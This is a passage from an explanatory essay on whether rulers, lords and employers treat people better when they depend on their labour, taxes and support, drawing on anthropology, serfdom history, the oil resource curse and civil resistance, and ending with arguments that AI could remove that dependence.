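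Other cases they cite also suggest that moving restrains leaders. When some !Kung settled down, central leaders and differences in wealth emerged. After the Lanoh of Malaysia resettled in larger communities, elders began to control younger people more. The Tsimane of Bolivia farm as well as forage and move less, yet they still make group decisions by consensus and penalise people who boast or refuse to share. Their norms seem to provide some of the restraint that moving provides elsewhere.

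The Hadza's neighbours, the Datoga, are cattle herders who may move often, but moving doesn't free them from their leaders, because the leaders move too. A man usually stays with his father's family wherever it goes. The first-born sons of household heads inherit positions of leadership, and some families are much richer than others.

### Needing people, but nobody in particular

Woodburn, who lived among the Hadza, traced their equality to how they got their food. He distinguished "immediate-return" societies, where people eat food soon after getting it, from "delayed-return" ones, where they invest in assets such as hives, stored food or herds. Investment ties people to those who share the work or own the assets. Thomson and colleagues explain that people in an immediate-return society can find food, make tools and learn skills without committing themselves to any particular person. The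 Hadza also avoided becoming economically dependent on outsiders.

They still could not live alone. A hunter who catches nothing for weeks eats other men's meat, and Mbuti net hunting takes many people working together. But someone who can get meat or companionship in any of several camps doesn't depend on any one of them, like Baldwin's customer with ten drugstores nearby. Dependence is risky when someone needs one particular person, or one small group, that could refuse.

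Followers may be safest when the leader needs them and they do not need him. Suppose a respected elder would lose 20 units of benefit if a family left his camp, while the family would lose only 2. He cannot make the family accept a loss of more than 2, and he has a reason to give up as much as 20 to keep it. If the family would instead lose 18 by leaving, he would need it just as much, but it would have a strong reason to tolerate him.

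Mutual dependence is higher in the second case, 38 instead of 22, and the power imbalance is much smaller. Yet the family is worse off, because the imbalance used to favour it.

Other explanations fit the same facts as Woodburn's. Hadza men were armed, and nobody had much property to control. So we cannot tell from the Hadza how well followers would fare if they could leave easily but had no weapons, or if their leader owned something they all wanted.

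Smith, Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues (2025), in *The 'I' in Egalitarianism*, tested another possible reason that hunter-gatherers share, which is that they dislike inequality. They asked 117 Hadza people to divide food between themselves and another member of their camp. Each person decided in private and could give or take food. When they started with more than the other person, 40.9% gave some away, but 30% took even more. Baylor University's *Hunter-Gatherer ‘Egalitarianism’ Is More Complicated Than We Thought* (2026), on the version published in *PNAS Nexus*, adds that 58.8% took food when they started with less, often more than they needed to make the shares equal. Across both situations, the most common choice was to take everything.

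In a real camp, the other person would have complained. Anthropologists use the term "demand sharing" for asking, loudly if necessary, for some of what a luckier neighbour has. The experiment removed that pressure, and people shared much less equally. This supports the view that sharing depends more on other people's ability to demand a share than on a private commitment to fairness. But many people did give when they didn't have to, and one private decision about food is weak evidence about how a leader would use power that nobody could challenge.

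### When leaving becomes costly

The American anthropologist Robert Carneiro made the difficulty of leaving central to his theory of how states began. As populations grew, villages fought over land. In the Amazon basin, the losers could move and clear new fields. In Peru, the losers farmed narrow valleys surrounded by mountains, desert and sea, so they had to stay and pay tribute to the winners. Carneiro called such land "circumscribed". His theory explains why early states arose in Peru but much less readily in Amazonia, and why the Pharaohs could take so much from farmers hemmed in by desert. It also fits Rousseau's argument that a strong man could not hold a captive for long while there was forest to escape into.

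The comparison doesn't rule out other explanations. Many farmers in Peru's coastal valleys relied on irrigation, which made their land harder to leave but also more productive. Rulers may have taken more simply because farmers produced more.

A computer model can change one condition at a time. Powers and Lehmann (2014), in *An evolutionary model explaining the Neolithic transition from egalitarianism to leadership*, simulated small groups to see when people would accept a leader and how much the leader would then take. The model works as follows:

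1. People live on 50 patches of land. Each person prefers either to have a leader or to do without one, and on each patch one of those who want a leader gets the job at random.
2. Each group tries to produce a surplus, for instance by building an irrigation system. Its chance of success is e^(−γ*n*), where *n* is the number of people in the group and γ is how quickly coordination breaks down as the group grows. Leaders make γ smaller.
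3. A group without a leader shares any surplus, and its land can then support more people. A leader keeps a share *z*, which lets him have more children, and the rest helps the group to grow.
4. Children inherit their parents' preferences, with a 1% chance of a random change in each. Followers' children move to another patch if the leader kept more than they are willing to tolerate. A fraction of those who move, *C*, die on the way.
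5. The process repeats for thousands of generations, and preferences that lead to more surviving children spread.

Powers and Lehmann set γ at 0.01 for groups with a leader, which gives a group of 20 about an 82% chance of success. They tried two values for groups without a leader. At 0.1, a group of 20 has only a 14% chance, and people who wanted leaders took over the population. At 0.02, the chance is 67%, and groups stayed leaderless because a leader added too little to make up for what he kept.

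They then varied how dangerous it was to move. When moving was safe, people readily left greedy leaders, and leaders came to share most of the surplus. Groups grew from about 40 people to about 80. When a fifth of those who moved died, people came to tolerate greedier leaders, and leaders kept more. Groups grew less because less of the surplus supported followers.

Followers also lost the option of staying put and living without a leader. In the model, people with and without leaders compete for the same land, and a person who does without has on average

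2 / (1 + *a*/*K* + 0.03*h*)

children, where *a* is the number of leaderless people on the patch, *K* is roughly how many of them it can support, and *h* is the number of people in the group with a leader. Take one leaderless person on a patch where *K* is 20. If *h* is 20, that person has about 1.2 children, so the leaderless way of life can spread. If *h* is 80, the figure is about 0.6 and it dies out. A large group can thus crowd out the alternative without anyone attacking it.

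Leaders need followers throughout the simulation, because larger groups can produce more surplus. Leaders become greedier only because their followers can no longer leave as easily.

Archaeology's *Model Suggests Benefits of Hierarchical Cultures* (2014) reports that followers in the model received more than members of leaderless bands, even when their leader took a large part of the surplus. They accept him at the start without being forced, but once the group has grown, the leaderless life they could have gone back to no longer works.

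Powers and Lehmann leave out most of what Boehm thinks restrains leaders. In their model, followers can move away, but they never meet to depose a leader. The closest the model comes is a limit on how many extra children a leader can gain from the surplus, which represents how well followers can resist him. When Powers and Lehmann raised that limit, leaders kept more of the surplus, however hard it was for followers to move. So even in this model, leaving and resisting both matter, and followers who can no longer do one may be able to rely on the other for a while.

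### Recent foragers and the distant past

In 2022, Manvir Singh and Luke Glowacki argued that many groups were settled, ranked and capable of large-scale cooperation long before farming. Many anthropologists think instead that humans lived in small, equal bands for most of their history and became unequal only with farming. As Thomson and colleagues summarise Singh and Glowacki's argument, recent foragers often live on poor land to which others have pushed them, and they deal regularly with farmers, so they may be a bad guide to people who had the best land to themselves.

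Thomson and colleagues' own work gives some support to this caution. When they first searched for foragers worldwide, the 400 paragraphs they examined described hierarchy more often than equality. They then chose the four African groups partly because these groups had shaped anthropologists' ideas about equality.

If Singh and Glowacki are right, Boehm's account of early bands that overthrew their bullies may describe only some of the human past. But the ability to leave can restrain leaders whether or not equality was the normal condition. The Chumash of coastal California, for example, had no farms, but they had large boats that only rich people could afford to build. The boats brought in new food from the sea, and their owners could keep much of the surplus. People who wanted a share depended on a few boat owners, a kind of dependence that the Hadza avoided.

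In *Egalitarianism is not Equality*, Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden (2025) propose calling a society egalitarian if its circumstances let most people secure their own status, autonomy and access to resources, rather than if outcomes are equal. They argue that no society is equal in everything, and that even those with a reputation for equality have inequalities in seven areas, including leadership, gender, age and reproduction.

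This definition fits the evidence better than one that requires people to love equality, since the Hadza in the experiment mostly did not act as if they loved it. It also makes it easier to ask who is left out. Among the Agta of the Philippines, who move often and share widely, parents commonly arrange their children's marriages. In some delayed-return societies, men have the right to give their female relatives in marriage, so a man may be free to leave any leader he dislikes even though his sister cannot refuse the husband he chooses for her.

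## Whether needing people's labour leads to fair terms or forced labour

Lords and slave owners needed workers at least as badly as any chief needed followers, because an estate with nobody to plough it earned nothing. Many owners still bought their workers, whipped them and hunted them down when they ran away. Need alone therefore did not restrain the strong, or these workers would have lived on unusually good terms.

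### Why a shortage of workers can lead to force

The economist Evsey Domar (1969), in *The Causes of Slavery*, revived an argument that the Dutch scholar Herman Nieboer had made in 1900. Where land is plentiful, people can feed themselves and will work for someone else only at a high wage, so anyone who wants cheap labour has to use force. Where others own all the land, people without land must take whatever work they can get, so employers have little need for force.

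Suppose good land is plentiful, and a farm worker produces 100 sacks of grain a year wherever he works and needs 40 to stay alive. He won't work for less than 100, because he could grow that much on his own farm, and a landowner who pays him 100 has nothing left. Even if a class of owners is given all the land, they will outbid one another for workers who can still move until wages are close to 100 again. But if the government forbids workers to leave, an owner can keep up to 60 sacks from each of them. In a crowded country, an extra worker might add only 45 sacks, so the free wage would be about 45. Force would then gain the owner at most 5 sacks per worker, which might not cover the cost of guards. Domar expected slaves in such a country to "become free provided they stay poor".

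Domar concluded that a country can have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work, but never all three. Rousseau thought open forest kept people free because a captive could escape into it, but Domar's argument implies that free land also makes a captive more valuable.

Domar took the idea from a historian's account of Russia. Moscow fought Poland-Lithuania and Sweden for 50 of the 103 years from 1492 to 1595, and it could not pay its large armies from taxes. It gave its soldiers land instead, but the land was useless to them without peasants to work it. From 1552 the conquest of the Volga opened up better soil, and peasants left the central regions in large numbers. Landowners competed fiercely for those who remained. Under pressure from the soldiers, the government gradually restricted peasants' right to move. Peasants were free in 1550, but by 1650 they were serfs,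 bound by law to a lord and his land.

The greatest Russian landowners had favoured free movement, because they could attract peasants from smaller landowners by offering privileges and protection. Peasants lost these allies when Ivan the Terrible and then civil war broke the power of these great landowners. Villages also objected when members left, because those who stayed had to pay the leavers' share of the taxes.

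Domar thought that scarce labour leads to serfdom only if the government is willing to tie workers down, and he admitted that he could not explain when it would be. The northern United States had plenty of land but became a country of family farms. The encyclopedia article *Slavery and Involuntary Servitude* makes the stronger claim that large-scale slavery cannot exist without a state that catches runaways and defends masters against revolts.

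### After the Black Death

The plague that reached England in 1348 killed between a third and a half of the population, by most estimates. The survivors had the same land to farm, so employers suddenly depended much more on each worker.

Parliament and the king at first did what Domar's theory would predict. An ordinance of 1349 required people without land or a trade to accept work at the wages customary before the plague, and the Statute of Labourers of 1351 set maximum rates. A mower could take no more than 5 pence a day, and a reaper 2 or 3 pence, depending on the week. The ordinance also penalised employers who paid too much, presumably because the government expected many to.

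Wages rose anyway. According to figures Henry Phelps Brown and Sheila Hopkins compiled for southern England, a building craftsman earned about 3 pence a day in the 1340s and 5 pence from about 1360. A building labourer's pay doubled, from 1½ pence to 3, by the early 1370s. Food was expensive for much of that time, so workers' living standards rose more slowly than their wages. In 1381 rebels demanded an end to serfdom. The government crushed them and cancelled the promises the king had made, but serfdom continued to decline.

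In Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic, serfdom grew harsher. *Was Domar Right?* (Klein, Ogilvie and Edwards, 2021) reports that lords there demanded more labour in the half-century after 1350. Between 1450 and 1500 the crown and parliament passed laws that let lords demand still more and restrict migration. By 1500 serfdom had declined in most of western Europe but was intensifying across much of the east.

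Domar admitted that his hypothesis did little to explain England. He looked for an economic explanation in sheep farming, which needs much land and few workers, but found that English wool exports fell by 27% between 1350 and 1400. He then suggested that landowners disagreed about whether peasants should be free to move, because the plague would not have killed the same share of peasants on every estate. Landowners who had lost the largest share would have wanted free movement, and those who had lost the smallest would have wanted to prevent it.

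The historian Michael Postan thought the labour shortage itself freed the English serfs, because they could take over empty farms or find work in towns. In 1976 another historian, Robert Brenner, objected that a shortage cannot explain both the decline of serfdom in the west and its growth in the east. He argued that the outcome depended on the relative power of lords and peasants. Western villages had long experience of managing common land and resisting their lords together. East of the Elbe, where lords had often directed the settlement of new land, villages were less able to do so.

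Brenner was right that the need for labour cannot explain the difference on its own. His own explanation is hard to test, because historians can easily infer that peasants were strong from the fact that they became free. The defeat of the 1381 revolt suggests that English peasants could not win by fighting. They may have gained more by quietly refusing old terms, or by moving to a lord who offered better ones. Much of the tightening of serfdom in the east came a century or more after the plague, so the two regions were not simply reacting to the same event in different ways.

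Klein and colleagues cite the historian Marian Małowist, who found that eastern European lords made concessions to peasants and relaxed their demands for labour in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, when the region was thinly populated. So in the same region, a shortage of workers led first to concessions and later to serfdom.

### How one shortage can push both ways

Two economists, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, built a model in which a shortage of labour can lead to more force or less. It works as follows:

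1. An employer decides how much to spend on what they call "guns". The word covers anything that makes it harder to refuse him, including guards, friendly courts and the confiscation of workers' identity papers.
2. He offers a worker terms. If she refuses, she gets her outside option minus the harm the guns do to her. With an outside option of 50 and guns that do 30 of harm, she will accept anything worth at least 20.
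3. If she accepts, she chooses how hard to work. More effort makes success more likely. The employer can pay her a bonus for success and punish her for failure.
4. He sells what she produces at the market price.

In this model, employers use more force on the workers whose effort they value most. Suppose an extra unit of guns lets an employer cut the bonus he pays for success by 1. He saves 0.9 on average if the worker succeeds nine times in ten, but only 0.5 if she succeeds half the time. Effort makes success more likely, so an employer who wants more effort gains more from guns. A worker is therefore worse off with a more productive employer, whereas in most models of free labour she would be better off.

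When workers are scarce, less grain reaches the market, so its price rises and workers' effort becomes more valuable. This favours force, as Domar thought. But workers also have better options elsewhere, for instance in towns that are short of workers. An employer then has to offer more to get the same effort, so he settles for less effort and buys fewer guns to coerce them with.

A labour shortage leads to more force if it raises the value of the output by more than it raises workers' outside option, and to less force if it raises the outside option by more. Suppose a good harvest was worth 100 to a lord and is now worth 120. He will use more force than before if his workers' outside option has risen by 5, but less if it has risen by 30. Acemoglu and Wolitzky think that in eastern Europe, the loss of population probably did more to raise farm prices than to improve workers' outside options.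 On this view, scarcity had different effects in different places, so Brenner's evidence doesn't rule out that it had an effect.

Workers' outside options also depend on what other employers do. A worker who is likely to end up with another armed employer has little reason to run away, so each lord's use of force makes it easier for his neighbours to use force too.

Brenner's explanation is compatible with Acemoglu and Wolitzky's, although the workers in their model never act together and each can only accept or refuse an offer. The price of guns in the model can vary, and Acemoglu and Wolitzky say that it depends mainly on laws, institutions and technology. Brenner's well-organised villages would raise that price, since a lord needs more men to control peasants who support one another.

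### Counting days of forced labour

Comparisons between countries cannot separate the effect of scarcity from that of laws and governments. Klein and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing villages within Bohemia, where all lords had much the same legal powers. They used a 1757 tax survey with complete enough records for 11,336 villages. In 84% of these, inhabitants owed their lord unpaid labour. The average village owed about 27 days of human labour a week, or roughly two per household.

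Villages with more land per household owed more forced labour, as Domar would have predicted. Where land was scarce, 10% more of it per household went with nearly 4% more days of forced human labour. The effect shrank as land became more plentiful and disappeared at about 17 hectares per household, but 95% of villages had less than that. When Klein and colleagues also counted the work of the draft animals that serfs had to bring, the effect was larger, and 10% more land went with at least 5% more forced work in almost all villages. They suggest this is because a lord could easily see whether a team of oxen had turned up, but keeping track of people was harder.

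Serfs could not freely move to villages with lighter duties, so the duties are unlikely to have determined how much land each household had. Because something else might still have influenced both, Klein and colleagues traced 5,199 of the villages back to a survey of 1654 and used the land per household then to predict the figure for 1757. This works only if no hidden influence on the duties of 1757 already existed before 1654, which nobody can check. The records also show what serfs owed, which may differ from what they did.

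In *Contagious coercion*, Raster (2023) finds that lords in Estonia demanded more labour where plague had caused greater losses. He estimates that the plague of 1710–12 reduced the population by 57%, but some manors lost nobody and others lost everyone. He compared these losses with written agreements that listed the work each household owed. In 1732 manors demanded an average of about 27 days a week for each *haken*, a unit of roughly 6 hectares that would support about two typical households. Lords demanded about 2 more days a week where the loss of population was one standard deviation greater. When Raster used recorded plague deaths to isolate the effect of the plague, the estimate rose to about 5 days, though with a wide margin of error. After two earlier plagues the effect was less than a day.

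Estonian serfs had few ways to escape. The German-speaking landowners could easily recognise a runaway Estonian, controlled access to the towns, and helped one another recover serfs. The results therefore fit Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, in which a labour shortage leads to more force if it does little to improve workers' options elsewhere. When reforms of 1816–19 let Estonians move, those who moved went to manors that demanded, on average, 2.28 fewer days of labour a week per *haken* than the ones they left.

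Lords and other employers have also used force when their workers were legally free to choose an employer. In nineteenth-century Britain, employers could prosecute workers who broke their contracts. Ashraf, Cinnirella and colleagues (2024), in *Structural Change, Elite Capitalism, and the Emergence of Labor Emancipation*, cite research that links the use of such laws to tight labour markets. They also cite a study of eighteenth-century Denmark, where farmhands' wages fell sharply when the return of serfdom restricted their movement. Landowners presumably needed farmhands as much as before, but could now pay them less.

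### Work that fear spoils

In *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, the economist Stefano Fenoaltea (1984) argued that force suits work that requires effort better than work that requires care. The threat of pain can make someone haul or dig harder, but it causes anxiety, which makes careful work worse. Careful work is also harder to check, since an overseer needs skill and time to judge whether a man has pruned a vine properly. We would therefore expect masters to have relied on pain for heavy, simple work and on rewards for work that required care.

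Mining fits this pattern well. In the silver mines of Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, forced workers carried and ground the ore, while the skilled men who cut it from the seam were all free. In the Chocó region of Colombia, masters freed slave miners unusually often. Fenoaltea explains that these miners extracted metal from loose deposits, which took more care than strength.

A resentful worker can also do more damage in some jobs than in others. Fenoaltea estimates that the average slave in the American South worked with about $200 of easily damaged tools, animals and other property, a quarter of the slave's own price. The vines that one slave could tend in a Roman vineyard had cost about five times as much as the slave. Although both masters needed the work, a Roman vineyard owner had more reason than a cotton planter to avoid making his slaves resentful.

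Bohemian lords divided work in a similar way. Klein and colleagues report that lords used forced labour for unskilled tasks that were easy to watch, and paid servants and labourers for tasks that took more care. Many of these paid workers were local serfs, so a lord might force a man to cart grain and pay the same man, or his neighbour, to do more careful work. This is strong evidence that lords chose between force and pay according to the task, because they had the same legal power over these people in both cases.

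But being rewarded is far from being free. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that forced workers often receive about as much as comparable free workers, and in their model an employer can use both guns and bonuses. An owner may also profit more from a slave than from a free worker who would produce more. If a slave produces 100 and costs 40 to keep, the owner makes 60. If a free worker would produce 120 for a wage of 90, the owner would make only 30. By Domar's reasoning, the owner would prefer the free worker only if that worker produced more than 150. Domar observed that many slaves in the American South were skilled craftsmen, and most of them remained slaves.

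The case of John McDonogh, a slave owner in New Orleans, shows how hard it is to judge a master's motives. Another economist had cited two American planters who let their slaves buy their freedom as evidence that the practice could be profitable on plantations too. Fenoaltea found that the two were almost certainly the same man, McDonogh, and that his slaves were skilled builders, not field hands. McDonogh once refused $5,000 for a man to whom he was offering freedom for $600, so Fenoaltea suspects he was motivated more by generosity than by profit. Ordinary plantation slaves, whose work required less care, had almost no hope of buying their freedom.

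### Mills and emancipation in Prussia

Ashraf and colleagues tested whether industry gave landowners a reason to free their serfs. They argue that machines are worth more when careful workers use them, and that workers take care and learn skills only if they can keep some of what they earn. Landowners who also owned machinery should therefore have gained more from emancipation.

Prussia abolished serfdom by law in 1807, but lords and serfs then had to settle how each serf would buy his way out of his duties. This took decades and went faster in some counties than in others. Ashraf and colleagues compared the number of water mills per person in each county in 1819 with the share of serfs who gained their freedom between 1821 and 1848. They chose mills because the landed elite owned them. In counties with more mills per person, a larger share of serfs gained their freedom. The link remained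 after they allowed for towns, the supply of labour, local uprisings and occupation by Napoleon. Mills accounted for about as much of the variation as serfs' outside options did, and for much more than unrest or the spread of Enlightenment ideas.

Serfs paid less for their freedom, on average, in counties with more mills, which suggests that lords there were more willing to let them go. If serfs near mills had simply been keener to leave, because they could find other work, they would probably have paid more.

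This is the best evidence that a need for careful work can lead the powerful to give up force. But it compares counties, and those with many mills may have differed from others in ways nobody recorded. Lords also received compensation, and they were settling terms under a law that had already abolished serfdom, partly in response to the threat from Napoleon. The mills help to explain how quickly lords freed their serfs, but not why the state abolished serfdom.

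### When lords made concessions

Being needed protected workers when force produced bad work, or when they could leave or resist. Either condition can make up for the lack of the other. English farm workers did much the same simple work as Bohemian serfs, but they gained from a labour shortage because other employers could hire them. The pick-men of Potosí had a skill that mine owners could not easily extract by force. An Estonian ploughman had neither advantage, and he owed his lord more days of work as the lord's need for him grew.

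Resistance could work even where peasants had little hope of winning a revolt. When Bohemian serfs rose up in 1680, their lords suppressed them with the state's help. But 16% of the 11,336 villages owed no forced labour at all in 1757, mostly because of privileges from generations or centuries earlier that lords had found hard to take away. Klein and colleagues explain that a village could use lawsuits, appeals and sometimes revolt to fight a wholly new duty much more effectively than a small increase in an old one. An old concession could therefore outlast the circumstances that had led to it, at least where it set a limit that everyone in the village could see and defend.

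Most concessions lasted only as long as the need. The Thirty Years War, which ended in 1648, had left many Bohemian farms empty, and lords offered building timber and lower rents to people who would take them over. In 1684 a farmer named Gottfriedt Vllrich, in the village of Ludvíkov, received one more year of reduced rent. Under the same order, he would owe the full dues once the village was full again.

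## Whether rulers who need their people treat them better, and what AI would change

A lord could watch his serfs plough and send men after those who ran away. A government depends on millions of people for things that are harder to seize, such as money they can hide and a willingness to fight, so it should have more reason than a lord to offer good terms. Enough states also have long enough records for us to see what happens when a government comes to need its people less.

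### Bargaining over taxes

Bates and Lien (1985) argue in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government* that a government in need of revenue may do well to bargain with the people it taxes. It gives them some influence over policy, and in return they pay more willingly. The more easily people can move their property out of the government's reach, the better the terms they can get.

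Suppose a king demands 40 from a landowner and 40 from a merchant. The landowner can't hide his fields, so the king collects all 40. The merchant ships most of his silver abroad, and the king finds only 4. If the king promises to consult merchants before going to war, and the merchant then pays 20, the king gains 16 in exchange for some control over foreign policy. He would gain nothing by making the landowner the same promise.

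Bates and Lien developed their model from the history of parliaments in western Europe. They expect particular groups to gain control over policy, depending on how well those groups can use markets to avoid taxes, so paying taxes does not guarantee a say. A peasant whose only asset is a field has little to bargain with, even if the king lives off the peasant's grain. Estonian serfs were in a similar position because they could not leave, though their lords needed them badly.

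Modern states need more from ordinary people than medieval kings did. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) draws on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they relied on their citizens for labour, taxes and military service. A state that needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even tax collection depends mostly on people who pay without being pursued.

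Schools are mixed evidence, though, because governments have also used them to teach obedience. A state that educates its people because it needs them may also be making them easier to rule.

### Whose support a ruler needs

Selectorate theory starts from a ruler's need for supporters rather than for money. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). In their account, every leader stays in office with the backing of a "winning coalition", drawn from a larger "selectorate" of everyone who has some part in choosing the leader. A dictator's winning coalition may be a few dozen officers and officials, while an elected president needs roughly half of those who vote.

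A hypothetical country has 1,000 people and a ruler with 1,000 coins to spend. He can hand out the coins to his supporters or spend them all on a water supply worth 5 coins to each inhabitant.

| Supporters the ruler needs | Cash for each supporter | Value of the water to each | Better way to keep them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 5 | Cash |
| 100 | 10 | 5 | Cash |
| 200 | 5 | 5 | Either |
| 500 | 2 | 5 | Water |

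The ruler is equally selfish in every row of the table. He builds the water supply only when he has too many supporters to bribe, and the people whose support he doesn't need get clean water as a side effect. La Boétie's tyrant, who paid a few thousand men to control everyone else, belongs near the top.

The theory also explains why a ruler pays his supporters well only when few other people could take their places. Suppose he needs 10 supporters, and a rival promises 100 coins to anyone who helps to overthrow him. Once in power, the rival could fill the 10 places with whomever he liked. If all 1,000 people are eligible and he chooses at random, a traitor has a 1% chance of a place, so the promise is worth 1 coin on average. The present ruler can pay each supporter slightly more than that and keep nearly 990 of his 1,000 coins. If only 20 army officers are eligible, a traitor's chance is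 50% and the promise is worth 50 coins, so the ruler has to pay his 10 supporters about 500 in total.

A ruler can depend on some people for taxes and on others for political support. If he has another source of money and only a small group of supporters to share it with, he has little reason to please anyone else.

### Rulers with oil

Oil is the best-studied source of government revenue that does not come from taxing the population. An oil field needs relatively few workers, many of whom can be foreigners, and the buyers can live anywhere. Across 113 states between 1971 and 1997, higher oil exports were associated with more authoritarian government. Political scientists who think oil caused this call it the political resource curse.

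In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found no general tendency for oil to hold back democracy. They collected data going back to 1800 and compared each country with itself over time, so that lasting differences between, say, Denmark and Saudi Arabia could not produce the result.

In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and agreed with Haber and Menaldo about most of those two centuries. But a curse could not have shown up in most of those years. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person (in 2007 dollars) before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the late 1960s, a few large international companies kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. Governments then took over the companies' assets or forced them to accept worse contracts, and takeovers peaked between 1973 and 1976. If oil harms democracy by making rulers rich,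 the harm should have started around then.

The record fits this prediction. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers became democracies at almost exactly the same rate as other countries. After 1980, other countries did so at more than twice the producers' rate. When Andersen and Ross counted only countries with at least $500 of oil per person as producers, the other countries' rate was five times as high.

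Haber and Menaldo had also followed 53 countries that relied on oil or other resources, and concluded that 45 had benefited or come to no harm. Most had become more democratic. Andersen and Ross object that countries without oil became more democratic still. Similarly, a drug may slow recovery even if most patients who take it get better, and only a comparison with untreated patients can reveal this.

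The timing makes their case much stronger, because few other features of oil countries would have begun to hold back democracy just as governments took control of the profits. But many big producers are in the Middle East, while the wave of new democracies after 1980 was largely in Latin America, eastern Europe and Africa, for reasons that may have little to do with oil. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent found no robust long-run effect of oil income on three measures of democracy and civil rights in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*. Schmoll and Swenson write in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse* that researchers still disagree about whether the curse exists, but that there is substantial evidence that a lot of oil makes authoritarian governments more stable.

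Countries that are running out of oil provide a test in the other direction, because their rulers will need taxpayers more. Among 36 producers whose output fell for at least ten years, 33 were more democratic ten years after their output peaked. Fifteen years after the peak, their democracy scores had risen on average about 9 percentage points more than the general trend.

None of this evidence shows that rulers treat people worse because they need them less. Oil money also pays for police, soldiers and favours, so an oil-rich ruler may be harsher because he can afford more force. When the oil runs out, he loses some of the money that pays his guards as well as his independence from taxpayers.

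### Generous rulers who did not need to be

Some oil-rich autocrats have treated their people well. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under a single ruler since the 1970s. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog 2023) compares how children fared in the two countries. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 by 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's small circle kept most of the money.

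Eibl and Hertog think the difference was fear. In the 1960s and 1970s, Oman's rulers faced an organised mass movement that wanted to overthrow them, and they spent oil money on schools and clinics to draw people away from it.

They then tested this explanation on countries around the world. In the 15 years after such a movement appeared, secondary school enrollment in oil-rich countries was 15 percentage points higher than in oil-rich countries without one. The results for primary school were mixed. Movements that wanted to secede rather than take over the country had no such effect, and neither did threats to governments without oil. Oil money lets a threatened government pay for both schools and soldiers, while a government with little money may have to choose between them.

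These rulers had little economic need for their people and still gave them a lot. Oil states are therefore poor evidence that people get nothing from a ruler who doesn't need them, and better evidence that such people get benefits only if they can frighten him. The benefits may also last after the threat has passed, because cutting them would give opponents a cause to rally around.

### When a government starts to collect taxes

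Economists and political scientists have tested part of the bargaining argument with experiments. In *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, Jonathan Weigel (2020) studied a property tax campaign in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Weigel randomly selected some of the city's 356 neighbourhoods, and tax collectors went door to door in those. Most people there had never been asked to pay a formal tax. The share of owners who paid rose from 0.1% to 11.6%.

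The campaign also made people about 5 percentage points (31%) more likely to attend a public meeting with the government or submit an evaluation of its work. Taking part was more than a formality, since it cost the average person roughly a day's household income.

Laura Paler's *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013) tested whether the source of a government's money changes how closely people watch it. She ran an information campaign with more than 1,800 people in Blora, a district of Java, Indonesia, that led some to think of the local budget as their own taxes and others as a windfall. Those who thought about taxes were more willing to monitor the budget and to act against politicians in office. The difference shrank when people also learned more about how the government spent the money.

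Both experiments support the claim that taxation makes people demand more from their rulers. Neither tested whether rulers then give them more, which matters most here. The officials in Kananga could have held their meetings, collected the evaluations and changed nothing. Paler's result also suggests that good information can partly substitute for taxes, since people may object to the theft of oil money once they know about it.

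### When people stop cooperating

Sharp thought that rulers fall when enough people withdraw their cooperation. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan tested this in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) by comparing 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that tried to remove a government, drive out an occupier or win independence for a territory. The mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 26% for the violent ones.

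People have therefore often defeated governments whose armies they could not have beaten. But organisers don't choose their methods at random, and may be more likely to avoid violence where a government is already weak or where they expect its soldiers to hesitate. Nonviolent campaigns also tend to attract more people, and a large crowd is more likely to include soldiers' friends and relatives. Campaigns often succeed when soldiers and officials change sides, as we would expect from Hume's argument about guards.

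Nonviolent campaigns have since become less successful. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reports that about 65% succeeded in the 1990s but fewer than 34% did after 2010. Only about 8% of violent campaigns succeeded. Average peak participation in nonviolent campaigns also fell, from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% after 2010.

Chenoweth thinks recent movements have relied too much on street demonstrations and too little on general strikes and other mass disobedience. Unlike a march, which only shows a government that people are angry, a strike deprives it of something. If this explains much of the decline, people still had leverage after 2010 but used it less. Governments have also become better at dividing movements and keeping their own officials loyal. The poor record of violent campaigns suggests that rulers have become harder to remove by any means.

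### What happens when machines can do the work

Three works published in 2025 argued that ordinary people have some leverage over the powerful because the powerful need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that AI could end that need.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare AI to oil. They think governments and companies look after ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in taxes and profits, and they can affect who holds power, either by voting or by threatening to revolt. Drago and Laine expect AI to remove the first reason in the following way:

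1. Companies find that AI does junior work more cheaply, so they stop hiring beginners. As the systems improve, companies replace more senior staff, until some need no employees at all.
2. Income then depends much less on skill, and much more on owning AI systems, chips, land and energy.
3. Governments collect most of their revenue from AI companies and the firms that use AI, because few people earn wages worth taxing.
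4. Schools, roads and unemployment benefits no longer pay for themselves by making people more productive, so governments spend less on them.
5. People who have neither income nor useful skills can no longer bargain for better treatment.

Drago and Laine expect the effect to be stronger than that of oil. Oil runs out, which gives a sensible ruler a reason to prepare his people for other work, and until then he still needs people to run the ministries and the army. AI will keep improving and could do those jobs too.

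Kulveit and colleagues describe a broader process, in which nobody needs to want ordinary people to lose power:

1. Economies, governments and cultures now serve people fairly well. This is partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because none of these systems can run without human work.
2. Companies and states that hand more work and decisions to AI outcompete those that don't. Leaders who would rather keep people in charge have to follow or lose their own positions.
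3. People then earn less and pay less tax. They also hold fewer of the posts from which an official can bend a harsh rule or a police officer can refuse an order.
4. Losses in one area make it harder to resist in others. Companies that profit from replacing workers, for example, can spend the money on changing laws and public opinion.
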